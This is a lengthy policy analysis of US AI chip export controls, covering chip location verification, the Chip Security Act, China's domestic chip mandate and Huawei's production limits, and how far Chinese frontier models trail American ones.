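Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be across the border in Johor. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Even a reply after 12 milliseconds puts it within 1,800 kilometres, which rules out mainland China and Hainan island. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and in practice at least 26, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

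A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be congested or the chip may take time to sign its reply. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance, so the servers have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

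A chip's owner can slow its replies to hide where it is. Speeding them up helps the owner only if the checker tightened the estimate by assuming typical network speeds, because no link can beat the 150-kilometre bound. A thief who extracted the chip's key or took over the trusted server could defeat the method altogether. The method also does not work for chips in a crate or warehouse, so someone could divert them before they are switched on.

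### Checking who uses it and for what

Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, distributors and a large network of small resellers. According to Oreskovic, Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that diversion probably happened with his "customer's customer's customer". Under current law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows, or has deliberately avoided finding out, that the chips are going somewhere forbidden.

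Sellers try to catch smuggling before the sale by checking the buyer. They collect its ownership records, the names of its directors and the address of its data centre, then screen these against government lists. Software can search company registers for hidden Chinese owners, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its data. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that outside auditors confirm sellers do these checks. The checks don't show where a chip goes after delivery.

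Verifying what a chip is used for is harder. A seller can check whether an order fits the buyer's business, since a small biology laboratory ordering thousands of chips would look odd, but a front company with a plausible line of business would pass. For rented chips, an auditor can use billing records to calculate how many operations each customer has run. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies, so auditors would have to share information. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes such audits more useful.

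Counting operations does not show what a model is for. Some of the most dangerous military or biological work may need fairly little compute, so a count would not identify it.

### What has run on real chips

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the signal-delay check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the chip prices in the Super Micro case, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips.

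Nvidia has also begun requiring location checks for some customers. On December 1, 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. The requirement is too new to have a track record, and it relies on Nvidia to check its own customers.

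Ansari describes software that checks how chips are used. It identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Those tests assumed a cooperative data centre, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work. The H100 also has built-in counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging and are not secure against tampering.

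A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip is still a proposal, with no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, then four more years before enough chips would have it. Random return requests and accredited auditors are also still proposals, though they need new administrative procedures more than new technology.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks, or something equivalent, a legal requirement. The version introduced in May 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), broadened the choice to include:

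- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- signal-delay checks through a trusted server
- other methods that the commerce secretary accepts

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the bill in March 2026. It would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose the mechanism, and a single one could be enough, so the law might not require any chip to report its location.

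Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. The objection is sound, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could fix this by requiring inspections at short notice.

The act is in the same negotiated defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, Techkoll reports, and was not yet law as of December 9.

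### Security, hidden controls and feasibility

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips. He said they would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The company had a commercial reason to worry, since Chinese regulators had just asked it whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely.

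Supporters of the bill reply that checking a chip's location does not require the power to switch it off. The trusted server needs only a signed number and the time it took to arrive, not the customer's data or models. This answers the objection to a simple location check fairly well, but it is less convincing about what might follow. The original bill also directed Commerce to study further security mechanisms, and some meters that researchers have proposed would stop a chip when it reached a limit. A foreign buyer cannot be sure that a later software update won't add such a control, though publishing the code and letting outsiders inspect it would help.

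The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call the technology untested against a determined smuggler.

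Some industry groups also feared that tracking would hurt exports. Companies that support the bill rejected this in an open letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that reliable checks would make it safer to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. They have a good case if the US government would otherwise refuse those sales, which it could do under the licence requirement it imposed on both countries in November.

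Even a strict version of the law would do little about chips already in China, because the requirement applies to chips that companies export or transfer after Commerce puts it into force. That could be as late as December 2027 if Congress passes the bill this month. By then, most of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate will be at least two years old, and newer chips will have made them less valuable for frontier training.

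## China's own AI chips and the order to use them

Chinese companies can also get around American controls by using chips designed in China. Huawei's Ascend line leads this market, ahead of chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and about a dozen smaller suppliers. The Chinese government has promoted these chips for years, and in 2025 it began ordering some buyers to use them.

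### From subsidies to orders

Some of this policy is public. In March 2024, Shanghai published a plan for more than half the chips in the city's AI computing centres to be Chinese by 2025. Data centres can also get energy subsidies for using Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work, according to *Domestic substitution in AI chips* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

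China has not published its strictest requirements, which outsiders know only from press reports. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China. On November 5, Reuters reported that government guidance required new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and the government had not announced the guidance, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*. Later articles, such as Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), repeat the Reuters report without independently confirming it.

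If a project already under construction is less than 30% complete, its owner must remove any foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. Officials decide case by case on projects that are further along, according to China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. It is unclear whether they measure completion by money spent, building work or servers installed, so a data centre with finished halls but empty racks could be above or below the 30% threshold.

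The guidance could cover most Chinese data centres, because most have received some state money (investingLive, 2025). Its reach also depends on whether officials count cheap land and tax breaks as state funding.

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a procurement list for government bodies and state-owned companies. The ministry has not published the list. By July 2026, Beijing was also directly pressing AI companies to use more local chips, according to market sources cited in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026).

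No published law stops a private company such as Tencent from buying Nvidia chips. Officials have instead used meetings and customs clearance to limit purchases, as they did with the H200. This lets Beijing tighten or relax its policy without announcing a change, but makes it hard to tell how many buyers are under orders and how many only expect them.

### What limits production

The United States constrains Chinese chipmakers mainly by restricting their tools. Its October 2022 rule restricted equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories and barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and its 2023 controls also covered some of ASML's older machines.

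SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines to print fine circuits in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects the ratio to stay at about two to one through 2030.

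SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies, or pieces of silicon, that it cuts from wafers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, puts the yield (the share of dies that work) of SMIC's two newest processes at around 20%, so most Chinese designers compete for capacity on an older, more reliable one. Large dies have lower yields because a single defect can ruin the whole die. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die.

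This probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026, has smaller dies than the older 910C. It uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C uses two of about 665. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the new chip has lower total processing performance (TPP) than its predecessor.

Much of Huawei's earlier output depended on foreign parts. American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024. Huawei got them through another Chinese company, Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C also found Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

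Other Chinese designers have since found it harder to use TSMC too. After BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, TSMC suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes, according to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

### From dies to usable chips

The path from a wafer to a working Ascend 950 shows which of these limits matters most at the moment. A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. With TrendForce's 20% yield, two dies per chip and Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of chips survive packaging:

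143 × 0.20 ÷ 2 × 0.80 ≈ 11 chips per wafer

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take roughly 8,000 wafers a month at 11 chips per wafer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even with a poor yield, the 950 would use less than a fifth of that capacity, though other designers and phone chips also use part of it.

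Memory is much scarcer. Each 910-generation die needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the three million dies from TSMC needed 12 million stacks. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million before the American memory controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The TSMC dies alone could have used up Huawei's share.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

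### Output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei has therefore designed its 2026 products around whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI's central estimates by chip and memory source convert roughly as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
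| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei. Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will amount to about 0.5% of Nvidia's total.

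Forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low. In mid-2025, the US Commerce Department put China's output for that year at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Tom's Hardware later reported that Huawei had shipped around 812,000. McGuire had included 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case, but the forecasts he considered realistic were about half the actual number. Even the aggressive case gave Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, so his main conclusion still holds.

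Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, counting dies already in stock, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI now expects it to make 430,000 because the memory for them is running out.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's production in all earlier years at 904,000, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. If both are right, Chinese companies will produce more AI compute in 2026 than in all previous years combined. The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk takes its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, which compiles them from outside analysts.

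DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market. Their share of computing power is much smaller because the average Chinese chip is much slower.

### An Ascend chip beside Nvidia's

The Ascend 950DT is Huawei's new chip for training:

| | Ascend 950DT (2026) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
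|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 or 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link speed, each way (terabytes per second) | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | | $40,000 |

The 950DT is about half as fast as the H100 but has better memory and links. The B300's lead over the 950DT is larger in 4-bit arithmetic, at nearly seven times the speed. The next Ascend, the 960, is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei's press release, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026), gives a speed of 8 billion billion 8-bit operations per second for a system of 4,096 chips, or about 1,950 trillion per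 chip, which is almost exactly the speed of the H100.

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300 million billion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 million billion for a 72-chip Nvidia GB200 rack. Tom's Hardware reports that it also draws nearly four times as much power, so each operation takes more than twice the electricity. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports, citing Huawei, that more than 1,000 910C systems have been deployed.

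The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Together they compute about as fast at 8-bit precision as 25 Nvidia racks holding 1,800 B300s in total. Inside an Nvidia rack, all the chips can exchange data with each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's system connects its chips through several layers, so data moving between distant chips may have to share a congested path with other traffic. Huawei says each chip can send data into the network at one terabyte per second, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows training.

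These training systems are barely in use. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that they were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start around the end of the year, according to the company's summary in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Huawei also said it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If these are 950DTs running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, the cluster could match the estimated training computation of Grok 4 in about five months, but it would need 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese labs to want systems this large within two years, which would take about five times Huawei's expected 2026 output.

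Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more in practice than on paper because CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is much less mature. The 910C's specified 16-bit speed is almost 80% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance, according to McGuire. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate, reported in the South China Morning Post, that moving an established project to Ascend adds at least 50% to its time and cost. Huawei has responded by opening much of CANN to outside developers and building the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming.

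### Which models trained on Chinese chips

Companies often announce that a model "supports" Ascend, which usually means that customers can run it on those chips after the developer has trained it elsewhere. Running a finished model is easier, since it does not need thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. The evidence for notable models varies a lot:

| Model | Use of Chinese chips | Evidence |
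|---|---|---|
| Huawei Pangu Ultra (2025) | Trained on 8,192 Ascends | Huawei's technical report |
| iFlytek Spark X1 (2025) | Trained on Chinese chips | Company statement |
| Zhipu GLM-Image (2026) | Trained on Ascends | Company statement |
| Zhipu GLM-5 (2026) | Run on Ascends and six other Chinese makes | Company statement |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 (2026) | One version trained on Ascends | Observer at a Shanghai conference |
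| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Run on Ascends, trained on Nvidia H800s | DeepSeek's technical report for the training |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training attempted on Ascends, then moved to Nvidia | Press reports |

Pangu Ultra is the best-documented case. It has 135 billion parameters, all active, and Huawei trained it on Ascend chips with 13.2 trillion tokens. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations (by the usual rule of six per parameter per token), three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 or the pretraining of Reflection AI's Beam. Ascend chips can therefore handle a large training run, but an outside developer might not be able to do the same, because Huawei's researchers were colleagues of the engineers who designed the chips and wrote the software.

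DeepSeek's experience suggests that training on Huawei's Ascend chips was much harder for outsiders than for Huawei itself. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has not published its own account. In August 2025 it announced that the number format in its V3.1 model was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, so it had not given up on domestic hardware.

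iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, has been on the American Entity List since 2019 and had little choice but to work with Huawei. It said in 2025 that the older Ascend 910B had at first been only 20% as efficient as Nvidia's hardware for training reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. That would be a large improvement, but iFlytek was promoting both its model and its partner, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

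The US added Zhipu, also called Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025. GLM-Image generates pictures, so it is weak evidence that Zhipu can train a frontier language model on Ascend. Paul Triolo, in his contribution to Graylin and colleagues, reports that a version of GLM-5.2 was trained on Ascend, but he does not make clear whether it was the version Zhipu released. Zhipu has reportedly fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model as Washington restricts access to rented chips abroad. That delay would be surprising if Zhipu could already train its best models on Ascend.

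Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Huawei's Ascend chips gradually, starting with running models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would move their main pretraining last, once the Ascend 950 has proved reliable or Nvidia chips have become too hard to get.

### Did export controls create this industry?

China began trying to build its own chips long before the 2022 rule, though critics of the controls argue that Washington gave Huawei a protected market and forced China to build chips it would otherwise have bought. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and the Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later. Huawei announced its Ascend line in 2018. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the speed of Chinese AI chips had grown exponentially since 2017, and that the gap to the best Western chips had narrowed from about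 tenfold in 2018 to threefold.

The trend before 2022 is a poor guide to what China would have done without any American restrictions, because American sanctions began before then. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, traces much of China's urgency to 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Within weeks, Xi Jinping told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

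Several measures did rise faster after 2022:

- **Investment.** Beijing started a third chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times the size of the first. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, while spending in the rest of the world fell, according to the industry association SEMI.
- **Patents.** The law firm Mathys & Squire counted about 42% more semiconductor patent applications from China in 2023–24 than the year before, compared with a 9% rise for the United States.
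- **Orders.** Chinese makers shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

The first two measures are only loosely connected to AI chips. Much of the equipment went to factories making older kinds of chips, and some buyers were stockpiling in case the rules got stricter. Chinese patent counts are also affected by subsidies and are a poor measure of quality.

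Cambricon's revenue did not grow in the first year of American controls, going from 729 million yuan in 2022 to 709 million in 2023. Chinese customers could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 for much of that time, and Cambricon was itself on the Entity List and had lost access to TSMC. Its revenue rose to 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 and 2.88 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, as the chips Nvidia could legally sell to China became weaker and their availability less certain, and as Chinese demand for AI grew. American controls probably contributed to this growth, but so did Beijing's pressure on buyers.

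The two studies with comparison groups, the one by New York Fed researchers and the dual-use goods study that CEPA cites, support the idea that restrictions encourage substitution. But both cover earlier policies, and in neither case did Washington also restrict the tools and memory needed to make the substitute. A better test would compare Chinese AI chip designers with Chinese designers of car or appliance chips, whose customers could keep buying foreign products. That comparison would still be imperfect because Beijing supports AI chips more heavily.

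Among AI developers, iFlytek and Zhipu, which Washington put on the Entity List, have gone furthest in training on Huawei's Ascend chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba have kept using Nvidia chips where they could. Being cut off from US chips probably pushed the listed companies towards Huawei, though iFlytek's close ties to the Chinese state would have pushed it the same way.

The critics also treat two kinds of control as one. Bans on selling Nvidia chips to China increase demand for Ascends, which brings Huawei money and engineers who find faults in its software. Controls on tools, memory and foreign factories reduce the number of Ascends Huawei can make. Xu told reporters that Huawei could not meet even Chinese demand, so in the short run a captive market adds little to its output, while a memory shortage reduces it a lot. The controls on foreign factories also hurt the startup Biren. In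 2022 it unveiled a chip that was briefly among the fastest announced anywhere, but TSMC stopped making it after the October rule.

American policy has therefore probably sped up China's switch to its own chips while reducing the total compute China can make. Critics are right that some of the new customers and software skills will outlast the controls, but they have little evidence that China would be making fewer AI chips today if it had kept full access to ASML's machines, Korean memory and TSMC.

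### What the mandate costs China

A Chinese buyer who has to choose a Huawei Ascend over an Nvidia chip gives up less than the gap between the two companies' fastest chips suggests, because Nvidia's B300 cannot legally be sold in China. The buyer's alternative is the H200, which costs about $27,000. It offers about 47% more 8-bit speed per dollar than Huawei's 950DT at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, while the 950DT offers about 12% more memory bandwidth per dollar. On paper, the two are close for running models. For training, the buyer of a 950DT gets about a third less arithmetic for the same money, not counting the extra electricity and months of software work.

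The larger loss is in the amount of computing power. By May 2026, Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy H200s. If they had all bought the maximum, they would have gained about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. Beijing let in perhaps a tenth of that amount.

While Huawei sells every Ascend it makes, the order for state-funded data centres mostly changes who gets the chips and does not by itself increase the supply. Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to include Huawei, state-backed clouds, telecoms operators and state-owned companies, ahead of independent labs with dependable access to Nvidia chips. Scarce training hardware could therefore go to organisations that are less likely to build a frontier model. But state buyers that give up Nvidia chips may leave more of them for private labs, which would offset part of this loss.

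Until November 2026, Chinese labs could avoid much of the burden of using domestic chips by training on rented Nvidia chips abroad. BIS's remote-access rule makes that much harder. Reuters reported in December that Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and rentals in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of that budget to domestic suppliers. At $20,000 a chip, half of 30 billion yuan would buy roughly 110,000 950DTs, or about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, so the three will compete for the same limited supply. Industry executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on Chinese chips could slow model development.

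In return, China gets protection against the next American restriction. Xu argued in September that Chinese chips may be less advanced but at least their supply is assured. The November rule strengthened his argument by showing how quickly Washington could threaten the foreign compute that Chinese labs relied on. Training on Ascend should also make later projects cheaper, because engineers can reuse their fixes for software faults.

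Forecasts differ on how soon China's push for domestic AI chips will succeed. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese production to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million H100-equivalents that year if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Both could be right if Chinese companies cannot afford to buy much more, because China could then meet its own demand and still have far less compute than the United States. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

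MERICS calls the policy "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete without AI development suffering. The mandate probably slows Chinese training now, mainly by keeping out H200s that Huawei cannot yet replace. The size of the loss will depend on whether the 950DT systems ship in large numbers in 2027 and whether developers outside Huawei can finish large training runs on them.

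## How Chinese frontier models have fared under the controls

The chip controls are supposed to hold back Chinese AI models. Debate over whether they do intensified in January 2025, when the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a general model from the month before. On a set of tests scaled so that the best result of the period is 100, SemiAnalysis gave V3 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day because investors thought good models might need far fewer chips.

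### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. It published the chip-hours for each stage and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
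| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| Additional training for R1 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The $5.58 million covers only the rent for one successful training run. It
excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, along with salaries, data and the price of the chips. Buying 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, and DeepSeek owned many more chips than that. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed in early 2025 that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, while *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) gives a total of 20,000 chips. Many people nevertheless compared the $5.58 million with the entire AI budgets of American companies.

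Critics of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had nearly caught up using chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. They also thought scarcity had made its engineers more inventive. For example, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, which reduced the slowdown caused by the slow links.

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought the H800s legally, through a gap in the 2022 rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost roughly fitted the usual fall in training costs. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but estimates of training compute are mostly consistent with his argument. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023, according to Epoch AI. If better algorithms cut the operations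 needed for a given result threefold a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 at the end of 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴. V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ and was clearly better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by much less than the headlines implied.

V3 is poor evidence of whether the 2023 ban worked, because DeepSeek already had its chips. But it suggests that the 2022 limit on link speed was too weak to stop a good engineering team. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

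### Kimi K3 and the other models of 2026

By 2026 the leading Chinese model came from Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16 and published the weights later that month. K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model. It differs from K3 mainly in having received much more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

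The White House stated in July that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. That would not by itself mean that Moonshot broke the law, because Chinese companies could generally rent such chips abroad legally until the November 2026 rule.

A rough calculation gives an idea of K3's training compute. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the share is about 3%, as in Moonshot's earlier K2, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took:

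6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Both inputs are guesses. The result would be about five times V3's total and about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Reflection AI's 6,144 GB300s would need about five weeks at 40% of peak speed, or about 14 weeks at the roughly 14% that Beam's pretraining averaged over calendar time.

K3's results varied widely by subject. scaling01 found that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Outsiders' tests show more of its weaknesses. The Decoder reports the coding and mathematics scores below, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) covers office work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the cyberattack results from a joint test by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and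 Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end web coding, rated by people | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office tasks with thousands of files | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath's hardest problems | About 39% | Close to 90% for some |
| Writing working exploits | 32% | 76% on average for top models |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

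Woodward and Rogoyski note that the exploit score comes from only 41 tasks and that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap. At launch, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It also passed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). But six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

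Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but labels the estimate speculative. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba was training its newest models in Southeast Asia, but that does not establish where it trained Qwen4-Max.

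### How far behind in months

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Three reasonable ways of counting give different lags:

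- 52 days, up to the day Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro
- 64 days, up to the day it published the weights
- 93 days, up to December 3, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model

Other measurements of the lag are mostly longer:

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
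| CAISI and AISI | K3's cyberattack ability, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on general tests | 2 to 3 months |

The CAISI figure is Chris McGuire's reading in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). McGuire, the critic of the H200 sales, puts China six to eight months behind overall. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had relied on estimates of six to 12 months before K3. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts then thought K3 might cut the gap to weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months and considered Moonshot further behind in pretraining than in post-training.

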